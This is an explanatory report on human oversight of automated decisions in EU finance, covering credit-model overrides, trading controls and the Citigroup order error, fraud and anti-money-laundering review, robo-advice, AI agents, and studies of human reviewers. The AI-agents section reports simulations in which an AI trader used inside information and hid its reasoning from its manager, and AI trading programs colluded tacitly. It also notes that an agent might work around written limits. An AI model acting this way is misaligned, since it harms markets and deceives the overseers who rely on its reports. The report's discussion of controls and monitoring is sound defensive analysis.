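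The bank's management body, its top directors, approves its rating policies and decides how much risk is acceptable. Senior managers below it must understand the models well and act on weaknesses. None of them would normally see Anna's file, but they should get a report if borrowers upgraded by officers default twice as often as expected.

The credit risk control unit designs or selects the model, monitors it, and tells senior management how it performs. It must be independent of the people who make loans. The European Commission allows the bank to have either this unit or the validation function analyse the override records.

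The staff who validate a model must not be the people who built it, since designers have a reason to explain away bad results. Validators compare predicted with actual defaults at least once a year, and should challenge the choice of method and data. A large, complex bank should put them in a separate unit from the designers, under a different senior manager. A small bank that is not systemically important (its failure would not threaten the wider financial system) can keep both groups in one unit.

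Internal audit reviews all of this at least annually, including loan approval and the validation work. Auditors could, for example, pull 50 overrides coded "contracted income" and check that each file contains a contract.

All these people depend on what the officer wrote down. If he upgrades a friend's rating and attaches a genuine contract, the file will look fine. The comparison with actual defaults is a better safeguard because the officer cannot control how the loan turns out.

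### Do the overrides improve on the model?

As an illustrative test, suppose a bank overrides its model to approve 400 applicants over a year. The model gave them an average probability of default of 12%, so it predicts 48 defaults (400 × 0.12).

Even if the model is right, the number will vary by chance. If the loans default independently and each has a 12% probability, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

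√(400 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 6.5

The bank also wants to know whether the loans made money. In the table, it earns €600 on each repaid loan and loses €6,000 on each default, as with Anna's first loan.

| Defaults among the 400 | Distance from the model's forecast | Bank's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.8 standard deviations below | +€42,000 |
| 40 | 1.2 below | −€24,000 |
| 48 | None | −€76,800 |
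| 60 | 1.8 above | −€156,000 |

Thirty defaults suggest that the officers had information that the model did not include. If the model's probabilities were right, the chance of 30 or fewer defaults would be well under 1%.

Sixty defaults give the bank reason to suspect that the officers are choosing worse borrowers than the model assumed, but chance alone would produce 60 or more about 4% of the time. A bank that runs this test on 25 groups of loans should expect about one such result even if nothing is wrong. It should read the files and wait for more data before drawing a conclusion.

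With 40 defaults, the officers may have done a little better than the model predicted, but the bank still loses money because it breaks even at about 36.

The bank should also test the grades that the officers assigned, as the ECB suggests when it recommends comparing performance before and after overrides. If the officers moved these borrowers to grades with an average default probability of 7%, the bank would expect 28 defaults. Thirty actual defaults would fit the new grades well, but 48 would mean that the model had been right and that the bank had held too little capital against these loans.

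Loans do not default independently, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. If defaults across the bank run 25% above forecast that year, raising the model's forecast for the 400 loans by the same proportion takes it from 48 to 60, and the officers have done no worse than the model. The bank should therefore compare the 400 loans with those it approved without an override in the same period.

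The analysis is much weaker for individual staff. An officer with 40 overrides at the same 12% expected default rate should see about five defaults. If he has only two, he may be skilled, but chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in eight. Among ten such officers, there is about a three in four chance that at least one would do this well by luck. Bonuses based on a single year's figures would therefore mostly reward luck, though several years of figures could reveal an officer who is consistently too generous.

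### The refused applicants

The test, like the monitoring of the model itself, covers only people who got a loan, because a refused applicant has nothing to repay. If an officer wrongly refused 400 good borrowers a year, the bank's default records would not show it.

This also limits what the bank can conclude from a good result. The officers chose the 400 from everyone the model refused, presumably picking the most convincing cases, so 30 defaults would not justify lowering the standard for the rest. The result might not prove that the officers were skilful either. The bank has lent to few people with such high predicted risk, so its model has little data on them and may overestimate their risk.

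The bank could distinguish between these explanations by lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If their true default probability were 15%, the bank would lose about €390 per loan on average, or €39,000 on 100 loans. The Consumer Credit Directive's limits on lending to people who seem unlikely to repay could also prevent such a test.

Cheaper methods give weaker evidence. A credit agency may know how a refused applicant handled a loan from another lender, but the amount and interest rate will differ, and some applicants never borrow elsewhere. A second officer can review a refused application without seeing the first decision, but this only shows whether the two officers agree.

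The ECB wants banks to be stricter about overrides in the borrower's favour than about those against the borrower. This makes sense for capital requirements, since an overly pessimistic rating makes the bank hold more capital. But an override against an applicant can turn an approval into a refusal, and mistaken refusals are the hardest errors to detect. A bank that also cares about fair treatment should require the same evidence and independent approval for overrides in both directions.

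### Very high and very low override rates

Neither the European Commission nor the ECB sets a normal rate of overrides. Each bank must set its own limits, including the maximum share of loans for which staff may override the model.

A high override rate can mean that the model leaves out something important. If most overrides carry the code "contracted income", the bank should consider adding contracts to the model instead of having officers keep making the same correction. For a machine-learning model, the ECB regards excessive overrides or a build-up of poor justifications as a strong sign of possible problems with the model's design, especially its complexity.

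The fault can also lie with officers who distrust a new model or have sales targets to meet. The record of outcomes helps the bank tell whether the model or the staff is at fault. If the overridden loans do better than the model predicted, the bank should look for the information the model is missing. If they do no better, the ECB expects the bank to tighten its override policy.

A low override rate may be healthy. The ECB expects fewer overrides for consumer loans than for company loans, because the information is more standardised and there is less to judge. But officers may also make few overrides because they accept whatever the model proposes, or because the paperwork is long and their managers question the overrides they make. Banks can investigate by having a second person review a sample of referred files without seeing the model's rating. If the reviewer finds good grounds for an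 override in 20 of 200 files and the officers made only one, the officers are overriding the model too rarely.

A bank's overall override rate can hide problems with a small group of loans. Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, a wiki entry on the rules for estimating default risk, describes a duty to monitor override rates separately for each segment of loans used to calibrate the model. Suppose officers override 1% of 9,500 ordinary loans but 20% of 500 loans to newly self-employed people. The overall rate is about 2%, which looks harmless even though the model clearly works poorly for the smaller group.

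Limits on overrides can conflict with the officer's duty to correct the model in an individual case. Article 14 of the AI Act will also require that overseers be able to make such corrections. If the bank reaches its annual maximum in November, an applicant with a convincing contract should not be refused a loan in December for that reason. A sensible policy would require the bank to examine the model and the earlier overrides once it reaches the maximum, and would let a more senior person approve further overrides in the meantime.

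### Models bought from a vendor

A bank that buys a model from a vendor has the same responsibilities as one that builds its own, and supervisors should assess the model in much the same way. The bank's staff must have an adequate understanding of the model, auditors must be free to examine it, and the supervisor must have full access to the relevant information. The vendor cannot validate its own model for the bank, but if it built the model from several banks' pooled data, the European Commission allows it to help with the tests that require access to those data.

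These conditions are hard to meet if the vendor treats its method as a trade secret. The documentation must allow a third party to reproduce the model's results from the code, but for a purchased model that third party may be the vendor itself. A bank can therefore have complete documentation but no staff who could reproduce the rating.

A bank that uses a vendor's model can at least test the results without seeing the code, by comparing the model's predictions with its own record of which borrowers defaulted. It should also find out whose loans the vendor used, because a model trained on salaried borrowers in large cities may work badly for a rural bank with many farmers. The ECB considers it advisable for the bank to have access to the information it needs to understand the main assumptions and validate the model, and for the contract to let the bank make or request changes.

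Overrides help a bank find faults in a purchased model, but the bank may be unable to fix them itself. If its records show that the model misjudges newly self-employed people, it has to ask the vendor for a change, and a vendor with 50 other customers may take a year or decline. Until then, the bank can refer all such applicants to an officer, which takes staff time, or stop using the model for them. The bank should agree with the vendor on how quickly it must respond before signing the contract, because the bank will have much less bargaining power once its lending depends on the product.

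## Oversight of systems too fast or too busy for case-by-case review

A credit officer can override a model because a loan application can wait for his review. A trading algorithm may send and cancel an order within milliseconds, and fraud software may check a million payments a day. People can't judge these cases one by one, so they have to set limits before the system acts, watch it while it runs, be able to stop it, and review its work afterwards.

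The most detailed rules of this kind apply to algorithmic trading. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep their systems resilient, set suitable trading limits and prevent erroneous orders that could disrupt a market. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets out the detailed requirements. Both have applied since January 2018.

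Firms still differ a good deal in how they follow these rules. In July 2025 ESMA called for more consistency across firms in the controls they apply before sending an order, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls* (2025). ESMA published the guidance in February 2026 as the non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

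The rules on algorithmic trading apply even when a trader approves each order before it leaves the firm, because ESMA considers trading algorithmic if an algorithm determines an order's price, timing or quantity. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision if a person has real influence over it.

### From the first test to the kill function

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to sell 1 million shares trading at €20 each. The broker's algorithm splits the order into 2,000 smaller orders of 500 shares and sends them out over the day to avoid pushing the price down.

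The broker must first test the algorithm away from the live market, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its use. When the algorithm is first deployed, the European Commission wants cautious limits, such as on the number and value of orders, and closer monitoring. The broker must test again after any material change. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change.

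Once the algorithm is running, software checks every order before it reaches an exchange. A price collar might reject any sale below €19. Other limits cap the value and size of each order and the number of messages the algorithm may send. After a set number of repeated trades, a throttle switches the system off until a designated employee turns it back on.

When an algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones, ESMA expects firms to limit the size of the original order and the running total of the smaller orders, as well as the size of each smaller order. For example, an algorithm might sell one million shares for a fund in orders of 500. If a fault stops it from tracking how many shares it has sold, it could continue after the 2,000th order and sell shares the fund never asked to sell. A limit on each order would not catch this, because every order would still be for 500 shares.

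The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. An algorithm that sends 200 orders a second could send 1,000 before the alert appeared, so the alert can only help contain the damage, and preventing it depends on the limits.

Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor the trading. According to the copy of ESMA's briefing published by AFM, the Dutch markets supervisor, the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and an IT department lacks the power to challenge them.

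In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue, a capability called "kill functionality". This cannot undo completed trades, so if a trading algorithm has already sold 300,000 shares too many, the firm has to buy them back, perhaps at a higher price.

The European Commission also requires firms to reconcile their records after trading and to run surveillance for market abuse that produces alerts by the following day. Once a year, firms must assess and validate their algorithms, governance and emergency plans. The risk management function leads this work and senior management approves the result. ESMA wants firms to state, article by article, whether they comply with the regulation.

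These rules matter all the more because the AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains why it fined the firm, describes what happened minute by minute.

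The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the size in a single field on the screen. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

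At 08:56 a pop-up showed a trader 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, in its *Final Notice* (2024), counted 65 hard blocks among them, which a trader cannot override. Most of the warnings were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode all of these without scrolling down. A final box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

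| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader loaded the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped some of them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected some because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended some after they had begun to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

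The algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, which limited the damage. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, including some from orders that it later suspended.

The staff responsible for monitoring did not stop it. Eight minutes before the order, the team that normally monitored such trades handed over to another desk because of planned leave. The covering desk did not escalate the 284 alerts it received about unusually large orders. As prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team, whose software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31 and followed up four hours later.

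The trader noticed at 09:07 that the firm's risk figures looked wrong and cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million, and within five minutes of the first sales a broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close.

In May 2024 the FCA fined the London firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

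Germany's supervisor then fined Citigroup's German firm €12.975 million for lacking effective trading limits and controls against erroneous orders, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). The firm had outsourced its monitoring to London but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024).

### Soft warnings and hard limits

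Reading 711 warnings at two seconds each would take almost 24 minutes, and the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. Most of the warnings repeated the same few messages for different shares. A single line giving the basket's total value would have been more useful.

Citigroup had such a warning, set to appear above $100 million, and the order triggered it. But because a data feed was missing, the message showed only that the total could not be found. When software cannot calculate an order's value, the firm should probably block the order. Clear wording is not enough either, since the final box showed $196 billion and the trader still clicked "OK".

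ESMA recommends that traders have to do something active to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. Which details they re-enter matters, because retyping 58 million into the same wrong field would have repeated the mistake, whereas typing the total value in dollars would probably have exposed it.

A hard limit works even if the trader isn't paying attention. Citigroup's New York desk had used one to cap the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 the cap stood at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that a similar limit in London would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup added one there 11 days after the incident. Under ESMA's briefing, a block is not hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it, and any change to a hard block's settings should involve the risk and compliance functions.

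But a $4 billion limit is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so a mistaken order for $3 billion would still get through. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but would also stop genuine large orders, and traders would press for exceptions. Firms therefore need hard limits for orders that cannot be right, and a few well-designed warnings for orders that are merely unusual.

Limits can also go out of date. Citigroup's system suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the firm raised this threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. At 5%, the system would have suspended more of the orders. ESMA now expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the figures when they revise it. A control that never triggers may be too loose, and traders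 will learn to click through one that triggers hundreds of times a morning.

### Fraud alerts and blocked payments

Fraud is rare, so even accurate fraud software produces mostly false alarms. If r is the share of payments that are fraudulent, d the share of frauds the software detects, and f the share of honest payments it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are real is

rd / [rd + (1 − r)f]

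Suppose a bank processes 1 million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software detects 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate payments. It raises about 5,090 alerts a day, of which 90 (1.8%) are real frauds. At five minutes each, reviewing a day's alerts would take about 424 hours. An analyst who finds that 98 alerts in 100 are false will also be tempted to dismiss the next one quickly.

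The bank could make the software less sensitive. If it flagged only 0.1% of honest payments and detected 70% of frauds, the work would fall to about 89 hours, but the bank would miss 20 more frauds a day. Managers have to make this choice in advance, much as they do when they set a lender's cut-off.

Many automated decisions are made too quickly for a person to review them first. Under EU rules, an instant payment in euros must arrive within ten seconds, so software has to release or reject it before an analyst could look at it. A wrongly rejected payment may be a nuisance at a restaurant, but it can be serious if the money is a house deposit due that afternoon. The bank therefore needs staff who can quickly correct the mistake when the customer calls.

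A bank can also ask the customer to confirm a suspicious payment in its app. This works well against a thief who has stolen a card number, but badly when a fraudster has talked the customer into making the payment, because the customer will confirm it. In that case a conversation with a trained employee is more likely to help.

### Human intervention in money-laundering checks

From 10 July 2027, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will require human involvement in some automated decisions that banks and other firms make to prevent money laundering. Article 76(5) allows firms to use automated processes and AI for such decisions, but only with data they collected through customer checks.

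"Meaningful human intervention" is then necessary for any decision to:

- start, refuse or continue a business relationship with a customer;
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside such a relationship;
- increase or reduce the checks the firm applies to a customer.

This list does not seem to require human involvement when a bank blocks one transfer by an existing customer, but it does when the bank closes the customer's account. The last item may create the most work. If software moves 3,000 customers into a higher-risk category overnight and the bank therefore applies stricter checks to them, someone has to intervene meaningfully in those decisions.

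The article covers acceptances as well as refusals, which is awkward for banks that open accounts online within minutes. A strict reading requires an employee to consider every new customer. A looser one requires only that employees supervise the process and can change its results. The strict reading fits the wording better, because the intervention must ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of "such a decision". Banks will presumably argue for the looser reading because the strict one would be expensive.

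Customers can ask for an explanation of a decision and challenge it, but this right does not extend to reports of suspected money laundering. The law generally forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, since they might move the money. The analyst who reviews the case may therefore be the only person who can correct a mistake before the report goes to the authorities. BaFin's sanctions-screening example, in which an employee still checks the data independently of the algorithm, would be a sensible model.

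The regulation also supports later review by requiring firms to keep their assessments of suspicious activity for five years, even when they decided not to report it. An auditor can then sample dismissed cases and check whether the analysts were right. Firms that share information through official partnerships may include AI-generated results only if the process had adequate human oversight. Without this condition, a false alarm at one bank could lead several others to close the customer's accounts.

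### Automated investment advice

A robo-adviser usually asks customers about their finances, goals and attitude to risk, then recommends a portfolio. Under MiFID II, a firm must check that its advice suits the customer, and its responsibility is the same whether a person or a program gives the advice.

Suppose Anna wants to invest €20,000 that she will need in a year for a house deposit. Because of a mistake in one rule, the program ignores her deadline and puts 80% of the money in shares. Every customer with similar answers gets the same bad advice, and many will notice only when the market falls.

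A firm can find such mistakes before the program has any customers. A questionnaire with eight questions and four possible answers to each has 65,536 combinations of answers (4⁸). The firm can run them all through the program overnight, which it could not do with a human adviser, and have experienced advisers examine any odd results, such as a large share of risky investments for someone who needs the money soon. ESMA's guidelines on suitability also expect firms to monitor these programs, review the advice they give, and suspend it if an error is likely to make it unsuitable.

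Firms cannot test every possible exchange when customers can write freely to a chatbot. ESMA addressed this newer kind of AI in its May 2024 statement on retail investment services. A firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, and must understand how the firm uses AI. ESMA warned that both staff and clients might rely too heavily on AI results. The statement also covers employees who use public chatbots without their managers' knowledge. It does not specify how many recommendations a person should review.

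A firm could reduce the problem by letting the chatbot collect the customer's answers while a fixed set of rules chooses the portfolio. Staff could still test the rules exhaustively, and would then only need to check samples of conversations to see whether the chatbot had recorded the answers correctly. Customers who are unsure can use their right under the EU's distance-selling rules to deal with a person.

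### AI agents

A bank might give an AI agent a chain of tasks, such as reading a fraud alert, looking up the customer's past payments, writing to the customer, and releasing or blocking the payment.

European financial firms still seem cautious about giving agents this much freedom. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports that ECB President Christine Lagarde said in a speech that most current uses of AI involve limited autonomy. In a survey this year, 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. The EBA's 55% figure for banks also includes general-purpose AI, so it is a poor measure of how many banks let software act alone.

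In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published final guidance on AI. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, the FSB wants firms to define when an AI agent must ask for human approval. It also wants oversight to be stricter where the use is riskier or more important, and to reflect how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

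The FSB dropped an earlier recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now stresses that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This seems right. A manager who tells an employee to clear the backlog of fraud alerts by Friday can assume that he won't simply release all the payments, but a firm that gives an agent the same task should make it impossible for the agent to do so.

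A person's approval is most useful just before an action that is hard to reverse, such as sending money or closing an account. Looking up past payments needs less supervision because it changes nothing. A reviewer who sees only the agent's final recommendation may miss an earlier error. If an agent performs ten steps and has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, it gets all ten right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The reviewer therefore needs the original documents as well as the agent's summary. EBA officials quoted in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* want checks at several points along the chain of steps.

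More checks cost more money. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. This is a second-hand figure for a single type of agent, but it shows why firms want to limit approvals. Limiting them can also improve safety, because an employee who has to approve 700 harmless steps a day may give the next request as little attention as Citigroup's trader gave the pop-up.

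Some controls from algorithmic trading would work well for AI agents. If an agent is allowed to refund up to €500 without approval, it could pay out €5,000 in ten parts, so the bank also needs a limit on total refunds per customer and per day. The limits should be built into the payment system, where the agent cannot change them, because an agent might misread or work around a written instruction not to exceed €500.

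Stopping an agent safely is harder than cancelling unexecuted orders. If a bank halts an agent that has frozen an account but has not yet told the customer or passed the case to an analyst, the bank needs a list of unfinished tasks and enough staff to complete them. American regulators are asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). In Europe, the ECB and the Bank of England are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

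Staff might also not recognise a misbehaving agent. Lagarde cited an experiment in which an AI model playing a trader acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. Although this was a simulation, it gives firms good reason to record which data an agent opened and what it did, rather than rely on the agent's own account.

In other simulations she mentioned, AI trading programs learned to collude without communicating. A firm would struggle to detect this through its own monitoring, because each program might stay within its limits and the pattern would appear only across several firms. Exchanges and supervisors can see more of the market, but they would have to distinguish collusion from similar reactions to the same news.

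European firms seem to have published little evidence on how often their staff catch an agent's mistakes, or how long staff take to stop an agent and finish its work by hand. Firms could measure both before giving an agent more authority, by planting errors in test cases and halting the agent without warning halfway through a day's work.

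## Whether human review makes decisions better

Researchers have studied for several years how well people catch a machine's mistakes in lending decisions. Their results are mixed and, on the whole, less encouraging than the law's reliance on human review would suggest.

Human review improves decisions only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, and the formula for referring cases depends on this condition. The reviewer must also avoid adding a bias of their own, which a count of errors can hide. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 50 German applicants and 50 Italian ones, and the reviewer corrects 40 of the German refusals and 10 of the Italian ones. The review halves the number of errors but puts Italians at a disadvantage that the model did not create.

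Reviewers can trust a system's advice too much (automation bias) or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). A lender needs to know which problem it has, because fixing one can make the other worse.

### When the reviewer sees only what the model sees

The most direct test with European bank staff comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. It involved 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources.

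The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. As borrowers, they each received 100 units of experimental money (about €4.30), which an investment turned into 300, and decided how much to repay. As job candidates, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to pick the best applicants. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and they favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

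Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third worked without AI, a third had the generic AI and a third had the fair one. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic it treated as relevant. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. To give the professionals a reason to choose carefully, the researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

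The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The table shows what this cost the bankers, who lent 100 units each time.

| Bankers' group | Average repayment from the applicants they chose | Average repayment if they had followed the AI |
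|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |

The bankers without AI did no better than random selection would have. Those with the generic AI could have doubled their gain, from about 10 units to 20, by following its recommendations. The human resources staff did slightly better with the AI than without it, but they too would have gained more if they had followed its recommendations.

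The AI had only a weak influence on the professionals' choices, but it still passed on its bias. Without AI, the professionals as a whole favoured women over men and Germans over Italians, although the bankers among them showed no clear preference by gender or nationality. The generic AI moved choices towards men and further towards Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, but German professionals still preferred Germans to Italians when they used it.

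The two accounts of the experiment differ somewhat on gender. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a reversal from discrimination against men to discrimination against women. The detailed results in the longer report show that reversal mainly among male professionals.

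The conference paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That describes the low rate of agreement well but oversimplifies the result, because a reviewer can ignore an AI often enough to lose the benefit of its accuracy and still follow it often enough to adopt its prejudices.

The professionals' accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable. They rated the generic AI as just as fair as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which they were using. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it. A bank will therefore learn very little by surveying its credit officers on whether they think critically about the model.

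The experiment put the reviewers at a disadvantage because they saw only the same six characteristics as the generic AI and could not ask anyone a question, so they could not have discovered something like Anna's double phone bill. It also probably made the models look better than they were, because the professionals chose among the same 528 people whose data the researchers had used for training. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this, but they don't show that review is useless when the reviewer can gather facts.

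Ben Green and Yiling Chen found similar weaknesses in 2019. They recruited members of the public online to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans and whether defendants would cause trouble if released before trial. Seeing a model's forecast made participants' predictions more accurate. But they could not tell how accurate the model was, did not rely on it more when it was right, and showed bias in how they used it.

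Their second experiment, published in 2021, had 2,140 lay participants and tested decisions as well as predictions. In the government loan task, seeing the model's risk estimate made participants more cautious, and this caution reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A forecast can therefore change how much weight people give to risk, as well as their estimate of it. A credit officer who sees a 6% default risk displayed prominently may focus on default and neglect other factors.

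Both experiments are now fairly old, and their participants were lay people working through cases online, not credit officers. But the Joint Research Centre's study found much the same difficulty among professionals.

Machines also did better than people on real loan records when both worked from the same figures. Liu compared loan officers with a machine-learning rule, using more than 30,000 contracts that a Chinese small-business lender signed between 2011 and 2015. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the officers did worse partly because they used fewer of the available facts and gave more weight to the most striking ones.

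CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* describes a newer randomised experiment by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, with 2 million loan applications in 40 states. Loans underwritten by a machine performed better than those underwritten by people. Chen and colleagues add that these were car loans and that the human underwriters tended to set prices too low to win business. These two studies compare people with machines, however, whereas a reviewer is supposed to add something to the machine's answer.

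### When the reviewer knows something more

A reviewer with information that the model lacks has a better chance of improving its decisions. Costello, Down and Mehta tested this in *Machine + Man* (2019) with 428 trade creditors (suppliers that let business customers pay later). The suppliers subscribed to a credit information platform whose neural network recommended how much credit to give each customer.

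A randomly chosen half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider that started at the recommended credit line. They could move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half kept the old screen. Departures from the model's recommendation grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it.

On average the extra discretion helped. Customers of suppliers with the slider later paid more promptly, and their credit scores improved more. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For listed companies, and for private firms that used social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Where suppliers were competing for a customer, the ones with the slider ended up with worse credit risks, although those suppliers' sales also grew more.

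The last result suggests that a decision that increases the risk of late payment isn't always an error. A supplier may knowingly accept that risk and offer a contested customer a generous credit line to win the order, but this would count as a mistake under a model that minimises late payment. A bank that judges its credit officers by defaults alone could misjudge them in the same way.

Costello and colleagues think the slider let suppliers use what they privately knew about their customers. *Technology is changing lending*, a discussion of the experiment, points out that the extra departures from the model fell mostly on newer clients, whom suppliers have had little time to get to know. These departures also appeared larger for public borrowers than for private ones. The slider may have just drawn attention to credit lines that nobody had looked at for a while. That would still be a benefit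 of review, but a lender could get the same benefit from a reminder to look again.

The experiment was short, and trade credit differs from a bank loan. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

Chen and colleagues examined a setting closer to a bank's credit desk. The Chinese lender they studied had used AI to decide all applications from 2021 to mid-2023. But because of a cap on interest rates, the lender could no longer charge enough for risky loans, and the model refused too many people, so the company hired loan officers. An officer now reads the AI's report, talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and decides on the loan and its terms.

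For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit on the officer's terms with the profit on the terms the AI recommended. The officers improved on the AI in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, or €50 on a €10,000 loan, so their harmful changes must have been larger than their helpful ones.

The value officers added varied widely around this average, and the study is most useful for explaining why. Officers added more when their notes showed that they had learned things that were not in the figures, such as why a borrower was involved in a lawsuit or whether relatives would help with repayment. They added less when they knew the borrower, had no experience of the industry, or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also added less late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target.

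This study was not an experiment, so the difficulty of a case may have affected both the length of the notes and the profit on the loan. It also covers only approved loans, so it cannot measure how many good borrowers the officers turned away. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans, which shows how willing the officers were to override it.

Human discretion looks less favourable on average in the 2025 results than in the 2019 trial. In both, people helped most where the model lacked information. Both provide little evidence about ordinary consumer loans, where the model already has most of what an officer would ask about from the credit agency's file and a few months of bank data.

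ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with Tian Lu of Arizona State University, offers more encouraging evidence. In Lu's field experiment, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This suggests that reviewers' performance depends partly on what their employer asks of them.

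### How people and scoring systems work together in German banks

*Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, found that German lending rarely pairs one person with one machine, the setup that experiments tend to use. The researchers held two round tables and 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten worked for lenders, and the others included debt advisers, lawyers and representatives of Schufa and BaFin.

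In the banks they described, the software marks each application green, yellow or red according to rules set by management. Front-desk staff have practically no say over a green or red result. They can look up the score behind it but usually don't. If the result is yellow, they can add a recommendation, and the file goes to a risk analyst, who is free to disagree with the rating. A red application gets a second look only if front-desk staff notice something exceptional or the customer insists.

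The analysts therefore exercise most of the human judgement. According to the interviews, they typically make one or two decisions a day, whereas Anna's officer has 20 minutes per file. The difference presumably reflects larger loans, since the study covered loans of up to about €1 million.

Front-desk staff still matter because they help customers fill in the form correctly and can recognise situations that the form cannot describe. One adviser told the researchers about a man who had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the rating system classed him only as someone with no income. In another case, a colleague agreed to process a mortgage by hand for a couple on parental leave.

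The same adviser had also seen experience lead to worse decisions. A sound application might fail because somebody in the credit department remembered that a borrower in the same industry had once defaulted. Another expert recalled a lender saying that it would refuse a consumer loan if the case officer had a bad feeling about it, even when the figures looked good. An applicant would find it hard to contest such a refusal.

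Everyone in this chain depends on data from outside the bank. Schufa says on its website, which the study cites, that its business clients have their own reasons to report correct information, and that it runs checks and random samples. A lawyer who represents consumers said that certain companies repeatedly submit faulty entries, and that he had never heard of Schufa taking this into account in its scores. If he is right, the reviewer at the bank may be correcting the same company's mistakes one applicant at a time.

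Some users did not understand the software well. Several overestimated what it could do, and one adviser was not sure whether it was AI. The experts said that the systems followed fixed rules and did not use neural networks. An employee who mistakes a rule-based system for one that learns may trust it to account for factors that nobody programmed into it.

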